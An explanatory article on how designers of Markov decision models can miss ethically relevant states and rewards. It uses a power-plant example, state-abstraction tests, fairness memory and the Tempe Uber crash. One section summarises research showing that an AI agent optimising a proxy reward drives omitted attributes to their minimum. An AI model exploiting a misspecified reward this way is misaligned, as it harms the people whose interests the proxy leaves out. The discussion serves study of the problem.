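# How to identify ethically relevant scenarios when specifying the states and rewards of decision models

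## What does the designer of a decision model choose?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. It came out of operations research in the 1950s, and engineers have since used it for tasks such as search and rescue, planetary exploration and autonomous driving. It is also the formal basis of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The designer of an MDP decides which situations the model distinguishes and which outcomes count. Part of that job is ethical, because a situation that looks ordinary for the task can still call for different conduct. In *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023) asked how designers could anticipate such situations. They found essentially no codified method even for predicting how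 a change to a model affects the people concerned.

### The parts of the model

An MDP has four parts. The states, $S$, are the situations that can arise. The actions, $A$, are what the agent (any system that acts, such as a robot or a controller) can do. The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$. At each step the agent acts, collects the reward and moves to the next state.

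A decision process is "Markov" if the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, treats this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future.

A policy, $\pi$, assigns an action to every state. To compare policies one needs the value of a state, meaning the total reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. The Bellman equation defines that value in terms of itself:

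$$V^{\pi}(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\,V^{\pi}(s')$$

The value of a state is the reward the agent gets now plus the probability-weighted average value of the states it may reach next, multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. A discount factor below 1 also keeps the sum of discounted rewards finite when the process has no end.

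The best achievable value, $V^{*}$, satisfies the same equation with the best action in place of the policy's action:

$$V^{*}(s) = \max_{a}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^{*}(s')\Big]$$

The optimal policy picks, in each state, the action that achieves this maximum:

$$\pi^{*}(s) = \arg\max_{a}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^{*}(s')\Big]$$

Once $V^{*}$ is known, the agent only has to look one step ahead. (Nashed and colleagues mistakenly print this last formula as the action that maximises $V^{*}(s)$, but $V^{*}(s)$ is the same whatever the agent does.) If the designer has supplied $T$ and $R$, a planning algorithm can calculate the policy from them. If either is missing, a reinforcement learning algorithm estimates what it needs by acting and observing the results.

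"Optimal" here means optimal for the model, whose equations contain only states, actions, probabilities and rewards. A policy assigns an action to each state, so two situations that the model represents as the same state get the same action, however much they differ in the world.

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) drops the assumption that the agent sees the state. The agent acts instead on probabilities over the possible states. A self-driving car can use this to keep track of a pedestrian who has disappeared behind a parked van. But a POMDP assigns probabilities only to the states the designer listed, so a state the designer left out gets no probability.

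### A power plant as a decision model

Nashed and colleagues illustrate this with a power plant that supplies several neighbourhoods. The plant should sell power cheaply, avoid outages, and avoid generating surplus power, which goes into batteries and slowly dissipates. It can supply at most a fixed number of kilowatts, and it meets either all of a neighbourhood's demand or none of it.

A state of this model combines values for several state factors: the price of power (LOW, NORMAL or HIGH), the current demand of each neighbourhood, whether each neighbourhood's demand is FULFILLED or UNFULFILLED, and a term for the cost of excess power. In each action, the plant moves the price up or down and cuts supply to some set of neighbourhoods, possibly the empty set. With three neighbourhoods there are eight such sets and so sixteen actions. None of them keeps the price unchanged, so the formal definition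 excludes an option that the designer may not have meant to rule out.

The transition function describes how demand is likely to respond to the price. The reward function penalizes service interruptions, charging more than the power costs to generate, and storing excess power. Each of these measured outcomes is a reward attribute.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the equation picks an action. Suppose that demand exceeds capacity and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the plant raises the price and cuts nobody off, the immediate reward is $-1$. There is then an 80% chance that demand falls and the plant reaches a comfortable state worth 50, and a 20% chance that the overload persists, in a state worth 20. The total is $-1 + 0.9 \times (0.8 \times 50 + 0.2 \times 20) = 38.6$. If the plant also cuts off one neighbourhood, it is certain to reach the comfortable state. If the designer sets the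 immediate reward for this second action at $-7$, its total is $-7 + 0.9 \times 50 = 38$, and the neighbourhood keeps its power. If the designer sets it at $-5$, the total is 40, and the plant cuts the neighbourhood off.

### Where the choices come from

Most machine learning systems that affect people are predictive. A bank or a court has records of past cases, and an algorithm extracts a pattern from them. Designers usually build decision models by writing down what, as Nashed and colleagues put it, they think is or will be true about the world. They set the rewards by deciding how good or bad outcomes are relative to one another, and they choose the states by forecasting which information will matter and be available. Data can refine the transition probabilities, but often there is none for the task at hand.

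This approach has some advantages. A designer can build in knowledge that an algorithm would struggle to learn, such as how customers react to prices. The model also need not inherit every pattern in a historical record, since there is usually no reason to include a factor such as race in the states. Nashed and colleagues are cautious here, because the true probability of a shortage in some neighbourhood may itself reflect years of neglected infrastructure, and a model can reproduce that neglect even if none of its factors explicitly represents it.

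Few people outside a project can tell why the designer chose one set of factors and not another. Nashed and colleagues describe the choice of state factors as something of a "dark art" guided largely by instinct and the advice of domain experts, and they point to published models whose variables appear without justification. Research on ethical decision making has the same problem, since its state factors and rewards are often placeholders that let researchers study an abstract rule. Placeholders are reasonable in a proof of concept but much less so in a system that someone means to deploy.

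Other researchers report the same habit in work that isn't about ethics. Sutton and Barto's chapter calls the representation of states and actions "more art than science". *A Survey on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Data Processing and Analytics* (2021) found that many projects arrive at their MDP by experiment and experience, and listed automating that step as an open problem. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) showed that the choices tend to stay implicit even on a standard benchmark, a collection of Atari video games that hundreds of researchers have used with the same setup. By default, the agent receives a stack of four processed screen images as "the state", and changing that number alters its performance considerably. Researchers commonly clip all rewards to between −1 and 1, so the agent receives the same reward for an event worth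 1,000 points as for an event worth one. Two popular software libraries end an episode when the player loses a life, and two others don't.

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "pruning information" for leaving things out of the states and actions so that a policy is easier to learn. In its example, a car could watch the eyes of pedestrians at the kerb to judge whether they mean to cross, or it could just keep a standard distance from other road users. Keeping the distance is far easier to learn, but a model pruned that far may contain the road and no pedestrians. The same white paper proposes a document called a Reward Report, in which designers record why they thought their states, actions and rewards were appropriate. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) provides a fuller template, in which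 designers also name the parties whose interests they mean to leave out of scope. Both papers were written for reinforcement learning and similar feedback systems, so they apply directly to MDPs. Outsiders can dispute a reason once it is written down, but the reports help less with a consideration that never occurred to anyone, because the designer has no decision to record.

A model can pass the technical test for a good state while missing a distinction that matters only ethically. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the size of a state matters less than whether it is informative enough, ideally sufficient to predict future outcomes under the agent's actions. In practice, the designer checks these predictions against the quantities already in the model. The plant's states might therefore predict prices, demands and fulfilment perfectly but contain nothing about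 who is left without power.

### Scenario, factor and attribute

An ethically relevant scenario differs from others in what the agent ought to do, or in how bad an outcome is, even though they look the same for the task. Nashed and colleagues give the example of neighbourhoods with backup generators. The generators make no difference to balancing electricity supply and demand, but an outage does less damage where people have them, so if somebody has to lose power, it should perhaps be those neighbourhoods.

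The designer needs to work out the scenario, the state factor and the reward attribute separately. The scenario is a fact about the world, here that some homes have generators and others do not. The state factor is the variable that represents this fact in the model, say $G_i$, with the values YES and NO for each neighbourhood. The reward attribute is the measured outcome that makes the fact matter, here the harm an outage does to residents. With the invented numbers from above, the designer might set a penalty of 5 for cutting off a neighbourhood with generators and 7 for one without. The policy then cuts off the neighbourhood with generators and leaves the other connected.

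An agent has reason to act on a factor only if the states include it and the rewards or transition probabilities depend on it. If neither depends on it, adding the factor only makes the model larger. If the designer cares about harm to residents but the states have no factor for generators, the reward function cannot reflect the difference between the two neighbourhoods. The neighbourhoods are then merged states, meaning situations that differ in the world but share one state in the model, so the policy must treat them alike.

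Every model has to merge almost all the situations it could distinguish, because each added factor multiplies the number of states. Merging states involves an assumption, which health economists have spelled out for models in which patients move between states of health. *Using Parameter Constraints to Choose State Structures in Cost-Effectiveness Modelling* shows that merging two such states is practically equivalent to requiring that their outward transition probabilities, costs and utilities be equal. With suitable patient data, an analyst can test whether that requirement is reasonable. By analogy, leaving the generators out of the power plant model amounts to asserting that an outage harms every neighbourhood equally. Most designers would probably want to check that assertion if they saw it stated. But the test needs two candidate states to compare, so somebody must already have thought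 of the distinction.

Decision theorists have worked on this problem for longer. Leonard Savage, who set out the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty in 1954, described making a "small world" from a larger one by neglecting distinctions between states. According to Binmore's *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply the theory outside a small world. A thesis in this tradition, *Rationality, decisions and large worlds*, uses "state space uncertainty" for the condition of someone whose list of states is incomplete, so that unforeseen contingencies can occur. In a working controller, missing states are hard to distinguish from merged ones. If a flood damages a substation, the plant's model still represents the situation by a price, a set of demands and a fulfilment status. The flood is therefore treated as one of the existing states,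 and the policy responds as it would on an ordinary evening.

Even when the states are well chosen, the reward function poses a problem because it converts every outcome into the same unit. Nashed and colleagues point out that the agent will then always accept a penalty now for a large enough later reward, whatever the penalty represents. For example, it will accept a blackout if it saves enough on batteries. A designer who adds an attribute for harm to residents therefore also sets an exchange rate between that harm and money, even if no one discusses it, and identifying the scenario does not determine what that rate should be.

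### The questions left open in 2023

Nashed and colleagues ended their discussion of state spaces and rewards by asking how developers can anticipate which ethical scenarios a model must distinguish, beyond what the task requires. They also asked whether checklists or other design processes could help practitioners extend their states and modify their rewards more systematically. Finally, they asked what processes could reliably uncover such scenarios without putting stakeholders at risk, where a stakeholder is anyone the system's actions affect, whether or not they use it.

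The question about risk is probably the hardest. Researchers can use stored data to test a predictive system for at least some kinds of unfairness, but most of a decision model's shortcomings appear only when an agent acts in the world and encounters situations that its own actions create. Nashed and colleagues conclude that full evaluation requires deployment, which is expensive, slow and often unsafe. Simulation helps, but they expect it to miss many failures, especially ethical ones. Designers can also spot-check a policy or calculate how likely it is to reach a bad state, but this requires a list of bad states, and such lists are scarce.

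Designers also have little record of past harms to learn from. In 2023, Nashed and colleagues knew of no rigorous empirical research on the harms that deployed sequential decision systems had caused, not even on who was harmed. Some later work addresses part of the problem. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), for example, language models play a stakeholder and a facilitator who propose features for the reward function, but the method keeps only objectives that can be measured in an observation space someone else has already fixed.

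"Checklists or other design processes" covers two kinds of help. A checklist is a fixed list of questions or items. It takes little time and effort to use and is easy to audit, but it contains what its writers had learned by the time they wrote it. A question about backup power will be on the list only if an earlier project ran into the issue or somebody imagined it. A design procedure is a sequence of steps that generates the items for the system at hand. For example, chemical engineers apply guide words such as REVERSE or OTHER THAN to each part of a process and ask what would follow. The safety consultancy Primatech warns against picking the results by rote from a standard set, because this is likely to miss important ones.

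There are procedures for designing decision models too, although not for ethical purposes. Health economists who follow the guidance of a joint task force of two professional societies describe the problem before they choose a model. For *The conceptualisation of cardiometabolic disease policy model in the UK*, the team worked through clinical and public health guidelines and then systematically reviewed earlier models before choosing the model type, data and parameters. This order matters because a designer who starts from the state space tends to ask which variables the algorithm needs, while one who starts from the problem has at least a chance of noticing the generators before deciding that the plant can do without them.

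## How does a missing distinction lead to harm?

Suppose the power plant faces a shortage and must cut off one of two neighbourhoods, A or B. Cutting off A loses 10 and cutting off B loses 9. Some homes depend on powered medical equipment such as ventilators. Each neighbourhood has a 20% chance of containing such homes, independently of the other, and cutting off a neighbourhood that has them adds a harm of 100. These numbers are invented. The example covers only one decision, so the comparison depends only on the rewards and not on the discount factor or the transition probabilities.

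### One choice under four models

A designer who never thought about medical equipment sets the rewards at −10 and −9, so the plant always cuts B. In the model, cutting B has a reward of −9, but the true expected reward is $-9 - 0.2 \times 100 = -29$.

Now suppose the designer learns of the problem and changes only the rewards. The plant has no information about which neighbourhoods have such homes, so the best the designer can do is add the average harm, $0.2 \times 100 = 20$, to the cost of any cut. Cutting A now costs 30 and cutting B costs 29. The plant still cuts B, so nothing changes for the residents. The expected cost is still 29, which the model now estimates correctly.

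The designer could instead change only the states, by adding a factor for each neighbourhood that records whether it has such homes. This turns one state into four, but the rewards are the same in all of them, so the plant always cuts B, again at an expected cost of 29.

If the designer adds both the factors and the penalty, the plant can choose separately in each case:

| Homes with medical equipment | Probability | Cost of cutting A | Cost of cutting B | Plant cuts | Probability × cost |
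|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In neither | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 10 | 9 | B | 5.76 |
| Only in A | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 110 | 9 | B | 1.44 |
| Only in B | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 10 | 109 | A | 1.60 |
| In both | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 110 | 109 | B | 4.36 |

The last column adds up to 13.16, which is 15.84 less than 29. All of the saving comes from the case where only B has such homes. The plant now pays 10 instead of 109 in that case, which saves $0.16 \times 99 = 15.84$.

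So the designer has to extend states and rewards together. It is easy to extend only one, because either a new penalty in the reward function or a new sensor can make it seem that someone has taken the harm into account.

Any penalty above 1 gives the same policy here, because cutting A costs only 1 more than cutting B. But if cutting A cost 60, the penalty would have to exceed 51 for the plant to spare B, and a designer who guessed 40 would get the wrong policy even with the right factors.

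An average penalty can help when the averages differ. If B had a 40% chance of containing such homes and A still had 20%, the average penalties would bring the costs to 30 for A and 49 for B. The plant would always cut A, at an expected cost of 30. If the model also included the factors, the expected cost would be 17.32.

### What merging states costs

In the first model the four rows of the table were merged states. For a single decision, there is a general expression for what merging costs. Let $w$ stand for the real situation and $s$ for the state that several situations share. Then

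$$\max_a \sum_w P(w \mid s)\,R(w,a) \;\le\; \sum_w P(w \mid s)\,\max_a R(w,a)$$

On the left side, the agent picks one action for all the merged situations, and on the right side, it picks the best action for each. In the example, the left side is −29 and the right side is −13.16.

The two sides are equal only if one action is best in every situation that the state merges. For example, if B could never contain homes with medical equipment, cutting B would be the best action whatever was true of A, and leaving out the factor would not make the choice worse. A designer therefore needs separate states only for differences that could change the choice, not for every difference that makes an outcome worse.

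When decisions are repeated, the mix of situations inside a merged state can depend on what the agent did earlier. After several outages in B, families who rely on ventilators might buy batteries or move away. The 20% would then be out of date, and the model could not correct it because the state has no record of the earlier outages.

### Actions and neighbourhoods that are too coarse

When both neighbourhoods have homes with medical equipment, the plant still causes a harm of 109. Adding another state factor would not help, because both of the plant's options are bad. A designer who noticed this might add an action, such as sending portable generators before the cut or cutting off single streets.

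Nashed and colleagues give two examples of models that are too coarse. If the price can only be HIGH or LOW, customers pay the HIGH price on days when NORMAL would have been best. If the model divides the area into fewer neighbourhoods, some people lose power unnecessarily. With the numbers used here, if a designer treated A and B as a single district, the plant would have to cut power to both, at an expected cost of $10 + 9 + 20 + 20 = 59$.

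The remedy in each case is a larger model, which takes longer to solve. The solving time grows polynomially with the number of states. Adding one yes-or-no factor for medical equipment per neighbourhood multiplies the number of states by 4 with two neighbourhoods and by more than a million with twenty.

### Accurate probabilities that carry past neglect

A model can also do harm when its probabilities are right. Suppose an evening with power is worth 10 to each neighbourhood, but nobody has maintained B's lines for years. During a shortage, B's lines fail 30% of the time even if the plant keeps supplying them, and A's fail 5% of the time. Keeping A connected is then worth 9.5 on average and keeping B connected is worth 7, so the plant cuts off B.

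Nashed and colleagues raise this problem about probabilities shaped by neglected infrastructure. The plant's action is optimal both in the model and in the world as it stands, so better data would only confirm it. To get a different policy, the designer would have to add something to the rewards, such as a penalty for further outages among people who have already had more than their share. Nashed and colleagues think a fairness audit could at least detect the pattern by checking whether interruptions fall mainly on one demographic group. In 2023 they found no research on how to audit sequential decision systems in this way.

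### History that the state forgets

A model can penalize adding to someone's past outages only if its state records those outages, and an ordinary MDP state may not. If the penalty is 10 for cutting power to A and 9 for cutting power to B, the plant cuts B in every shortage. After ten shortages the residents of B have a fair complaint, but the model represents the eleventh shortage the same way as the first.

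Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, call this kind of fairness non-Markovian because it depends on the history of states and actions, not only on the present state. In their example, 80,000 doses of vaccine are divided between two countries. One plan sends 20,000 doses a month to the first country for two months, then the same to the second. Another sends 10,000 a month to each for four months. Both countries end up with 40,000 doses under either plan, so a check at the end finds no difference, although under the first plan the second country has no vaccine for the first two months.

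In their framework, a status function takes the history so far and returns a number for each stakeholder, such as the doses received. A second function combines these numbers into a fairness score. The designer can compute this score at the end, at fixed intervals, at every step, or after an event such as the delivery of each million doses.

Their remedy is to add memory to the state, with a finite set of memory values and a rule for updating them after each step. They prove that this can make the status function depend on the current state alone if and only if the function is "value-regular". A function is value-regular if it takes finitely many values and, for each value, a machine with a fixed number of internal settings could recognise the histories that lead to it. The neighbourhood that the plant cut last qualifies, but a count of outages with no upper limit doesn't. A designer can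 still store the count if the system runs for a limited time.

One such factor is enough for the plant to alternate its cuts. Suppose the state records which neighbourhood lost power last, and cutting the same one twice in a row costs an extra 2. After a cut to B, cutting B again costs 11 and cutting A costs 10, so the plant cuts A. Next time B costs 9 and A costs 12, so it returns to B. Without the penalty, recording the last cut would change nothing, because cutting B would always cost less. Alamdari and colleagues add that standard MDP methods apply if the fairness scores at successive steps add up over time the way rewards do.

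They also tested how well agents learn with such a memory. In a simulated shop, a server hands out one doughnut per step for 100 steps among five customers, who are not always at the counter, and earns more reward for an even distribution. One learning agent's state included the number of doughnuts each customer had received. Another, which used their algorithm FairQCM, had the same memory and also trained on copies of each experience with different counts. FairQCM outscored the other learning agents. A simulation of bank lending to two groups gave a similar result, and every method reached the bank's 10% profit target. The two doughnut agents had the same states and rewards, so adding the memory makes a fair policy available but doesn't guarantee that a learning algorithm will find it.

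A long memory also takes a lot of computation. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving older outcomes less weight, so that the memory stays bounded however long the system runs. For power cuts, old outages would gradually stop counting, which the people who sat through them may not accept.

### When an omitted attribute costs without limit

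In the medical example, the loss from the omission is limited to 15.84 per shortage. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when an omission can cause an arbitrarily large loss. Its model is about AI agents in general and has no transition probabilities or policy, so it applies to MDPs only by analogy. It also concerns missing reward attributes, not missing state factors.

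They describe the world by $L$ attributes. Human utility, $U$, is continuous and increases with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state $s$ of the world is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is a continuous function that also increases with every attribute. Each attribute $i$ has a lowest possible value, $b_i$. The robot receives a proxy utility that depends on only some of the attributes, and it pushes that proxy towards its highest feasible value.

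Their first theorem is that if this process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would increase the proxy's value, so the process would not have settled.

That need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. The second theorem covers the cases where it isn't. Suppose that for every $u$, the set of feasible states that give people at least utility $u$ is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than $u$. Then for every $u$, every continuous, strictly increasing proxy that omits at least one attribute, and every omitted attribute $k$, there is a threshold $B$ such that if $b_k < B$, optimising the proxy eventually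 brings utility down to $u$ or below. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the guarantee fails if the compactness condition does.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The robot maximises a proxy that includes only two of them. In the paper's simulation, utility rises at first and then falls below its starting level, whichever two attributes the designers choose. Suppose, using values not taken from the paper, that revenue and engagement quality start at 3 and the other two at 6, so that utility is 18. A robot that maximises the first two raises each to about 7.07 and reduces the others to zero. Utility falls to about 14.1, while the highest feasible utility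 is 20.

The loss in this example is limited, however, because the robot stops reducing diversity at zero. The square of a negative number is positive, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the example as meeting the conditions of their second theorem, but strictly it doesn't, because the theorem requires $C$ to increase with every attribute over the whole range.

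These conditions roughly indicate which omissions a designer should worry about most. The plant gains nothing from harm to people on ventilators and causes it only when it happens to cut power to a neighbourhood where they live. But if the plant also assigns the repair crews, and the rewards cover sales and this year's outages but not the condition of the lines, it saves money with every crew it withdraws from routine maintenance. The rewards then favour a policy that reduces maintenance as far as the actions allow.

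Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The robot could leave the omitted attributes unchanged, but they concede that this is hard to require when the set of attributes is large and unknown. Or people could revise the proxy regularly, each time choosing the attributes that matter most then. They prove that this improves utility as long as the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to the revisions, and some attributes still matter more than others. But people can only choose attributes they know about. Even a complete list may not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), which builds on this model, identifies conditions under which catastrophic proxies can exist although the agent cares about all the same attributes as people.

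### The crash in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has documented a missing distinction in a real system. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. A human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, it generally assigned a vehicle in a lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing path from their movement,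 but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

The software never classified this woman as a pedestrian. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the classification then switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". At each switch the software discarded her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the next lane. The NTSB's separate *Vehicle Automation Report* states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

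The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking in such an emergency, in case of a false alarm, and then not to brake hard if that could only soften the impact. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

The missing category was one cause among several. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was watching her phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks. The NTSB also concluded that the company had not adequately managed the risk from the software's known kinds of limitation, including its inability to predict the path of a pedestrian crossing mid-block.

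The people who supervised Uber's cars knew about jaywalkers, but the prediction software had no goal to assign to them. The cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators had occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and their training covered it. After the crash, Uber added the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, made the software keep an object's history when its class changed, and removed the one-second delay. When Uber ran the crash data through a revised version, the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before it.

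Uber's system only partly resembles an MDP. Its classes and goals served as state factors, it discarded history it needed, and the delay made an action unavailable when it mattered. But the NTSB describes no reward function and no policy computed from one, and much of the problem was in perception. A POMDP could have kept probabilities on "pedestrian", "bicycle" and "vehicle" instead of switching between them, but its designer would still have had to include mid-block crossings. Uber's engineers also had a strong practical reason to include jaywalkers, because driving without collisions requires avoiding them, whereas designers have no such reason to include a distinction that matters only ethically.

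### More recent cases

More recent official findings are less explicit about what a design left out. The NTSB (2026) reported on two fatal crashes in which cars using Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, failed to stop for stationary vehicles. It concluded that the drivers' overreliance on the system contributed to both crashes, which is mainly a finding about how drivers supervise the system.

In June 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled 3,871 cars after at least 13 incidents in which one drove onto a closed freeway. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) describes the planned remedy as an update with which the cars will detect construction zones and avoid entering them. This suggests that the software may have lacked a distinction, though a recall is not an accident investigation and does not establish whether the software had no category for a closed road or had one and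 failed to recognise it. The problem persisted, and on 30 November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars because they had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

An earlier Waymo recall looks more like a case of a factor that was included but not penalized enough. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the cars could detect standing water on faster roads and slow down, but still fail to stop. The comparison is loose because no public information shows how the software weighed the water against continuing the trip.

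In a case from Austin, Texas, the software had the relevant distinction, but a person supplied the wrong value. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings. In January 2026 a Waymo car stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Another state factor would not have prevented this. In November the US road safety regulator opened a recall query, which is an inquiry and not yet a finding, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

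## Which distinctions are ethically relevant?

Adding a yes-or-no factor for each of $N$ neighbourhoods multiplies the number of states by $2^N$, or 1,024 for ten neighbourhoods. If the price of power has three levels, each of the ten neighbourhoods has three levels of demand, and each either has power or doesn't, the plant's model has about 181 million states. Recording which neighbourhoods contain homes with medical equipment raises the total to about 186 billion, and a second factor of the same kind would multiply it by 1,024 again.

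Some facts increase the number of states less than others. If the designer knows which neighbourhoods have backup generators, and this never changes, the reward function can contain a different penalty for each neighbourhood without adding any states. A factor that affects the whole city, such as a heatwave, only doubles the number of states. But patients on ventilators move house, go into hospital and come home, so the state has to record where they are. A designer who includes every distinction that might matter will soon have a model too large to solve, so designers need some test of relevance.

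### When situations can share a state

Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied this question for technical reasons, under the name "state abstraction". Li, Walsh and Littman brought the earlier work together in 2006, and the thesis *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates their five tests. The tests were made for MDPs, so they apply here directly. Most of them use the value of an action, $Q^{*}(s,a)$, which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. This is the expression in square brackets in the Bellman equation for $V^{*}$.

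The table lists the tests from strictest to loosest and applies them to the earlier shortage. The penalty is 10 for cutting off neighbourhood A and 9 for cutting off B, and it rises by 100 if the neighbourhood cut off has homes with medical equipment. In the four situations, such homes are in neither neighbourhood, only in A, only in B, or in both.

| What situations must share before they can be merged | States left if the rewards include the harm | States left if they omit it |
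|---|---|---|
| The same reward for each action, and the same probability of reaching each merged state | 4 | 1 |
| The same value for each action, whatever policy follows | 4 | 1 |
| The same value for each action, if the optimal policy follows | 4 | 1 |
| The same best action, with the same value | 3 | 1 |
| The same best action | 2 | 1 |

If the homes are in neither neighbourhood or only in A, the best action is to cut B at a cost of 9, so a designer can merge these two situations under the test "same best action, with the same value". If the homes are in both neighbourhoods, the best action is still to cut B, but at a cost of 109, so only the loosest test, which requires just the same best action, allows a designer to merge this situation with the other two.

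Any merger that passes one test also passes all the looser ones. Li, Walsh and Littman proved that planning in the merged model still produces an optimal policy under every test except the loosest. A later paper, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman, 2006), illustrates the difference with a small grid world that has four state variables. Requiring equal action values kept three variables, requiring the same best action with the same value kept two, and requiring only the same best action kept one. Planning with that one variable gave a suboptimal policy.

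The loosest test fails because a difference that cannot change the current choice may still matter to an earlier one. Suppose a neighbourhood will lose power this evening whatever the plant does. The outage does a harm of 5 if residents have been warned and 15 if they haven't, and the plant can send a warning at noon at a cost of 1. The plant's best action in the evening is the same in both cases, so the loosest test merges them. In the merged model, sending the warning costs 1 and leads to the same state as not sending it, so the optimal policy never sends it. The plant saves 1, but residents suffer 10 more harm. When decisions are repeated, a designer therefore also has to separate situations that are better or worse to end up in, even if the best action in them is the same.

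A designer usually wants to know about a whole factor, not about a pair of situations. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, call a factor irrelevant in a given state if some action is optimal whatever value the factor takes. With $y$ for the factor in question and $x$ for all the others, the condition is

$$\exists a \;\; \forall y \;\; \forall a' : \quad Q^{*}(x,y,a) \ge Q^{*}(x,y,a')$$

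This was tested on a simulated taxi with 500 states. After 25 separate training runs, a statistical test showed that the passenger's destination was irrelevant while the passenger was still waiting. Once the passenger was in the taxi, the destination mattered almost everywhere. Similarly, medical equipment matters at the plant during a shortage but not on an ordinary day.

Jong and Stone also warn that if two variables carry the same information, each is irrelevant as long as the other is present. A designer who has both a register of patients and a count of ventilators could test them one at a time, find that the model can do without either one, and mistakenly drop both.

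### Why the task reward gives the wrong answer

The last column of the table contains only ones. Every test compares rewards, probabilities or values already in the model. If the rewards omit the harm to patients, all four situations have the same rewards and probabilities, so they meet even the strictest test for merging. The designer then has a correct proof that merging them loses nothing under the reward function as written.

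So these tests cannot find an ethical distinction that the rewards leave out. They also work by simplifying a detailed model, so they cannot identify a factor that the model lacks. They become useful once someone has suggested both a harm and a factor. The designer can then solve a small version of the model with and without the factor and see how much the result changes. In one such comparison, the expected cost of a shortage fell from 29 to 13.16.

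A designer can adapt the tests by asking which actions are permissible instead of which is optimal. This version is an analogy, not an established result. Let $\mathrm{Perm}(w)$ be the set of actions that a moral theory permits in situation $w$. Several situations can share a state $s$ without forcing the agent to do wrong if at least one action is permissible in all of them:

$$\bigcap_{w \in s} \mathrm{Perm}(w) \neq \varnothing$$

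Suppose a rule forbids the plant from cutting off homes with medical equipment if it could cut off a neighbourhood without them. If only one of neighbourhoods A and B has such homes, the plant may cut off only the other. If both or neither have them, it may cut off either. A designer who merges "only in A" and "only in B" into one state guarantees that the plant will sometimes break the rule.

The designer has to check all the situations together, not only in pairs. One action is permissible in both "neither" and "only in A", and another is permissible in both "neither" and "only in B", but no action is permissible in all three. The designer also has to compare how bad the outcomes are, because in the noon warning example the plant does nothing impermissible in the evening and the residents are still worse off. Even if a permissible action exists, a policy that maximises the task reward may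 not choose it, so the designer has to include the rule in the rewards or use it to constrain the policy.

*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) represents ethically relevant properties as true-or-false variables and calls an action permissible if every development that might follow from it is acceptable. If no action meets this standard, the permissible actions are those with the highest probability of an acceptable development.

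### The answer depends on the moral theory

Someone who wants to minimise total harm needs to know where the patients are, while someone who thinks neighbourhoods should simply take turns needs to know which one lost power last and can ignore the patients. A state space built only for one of these views would leave out information the other needs.

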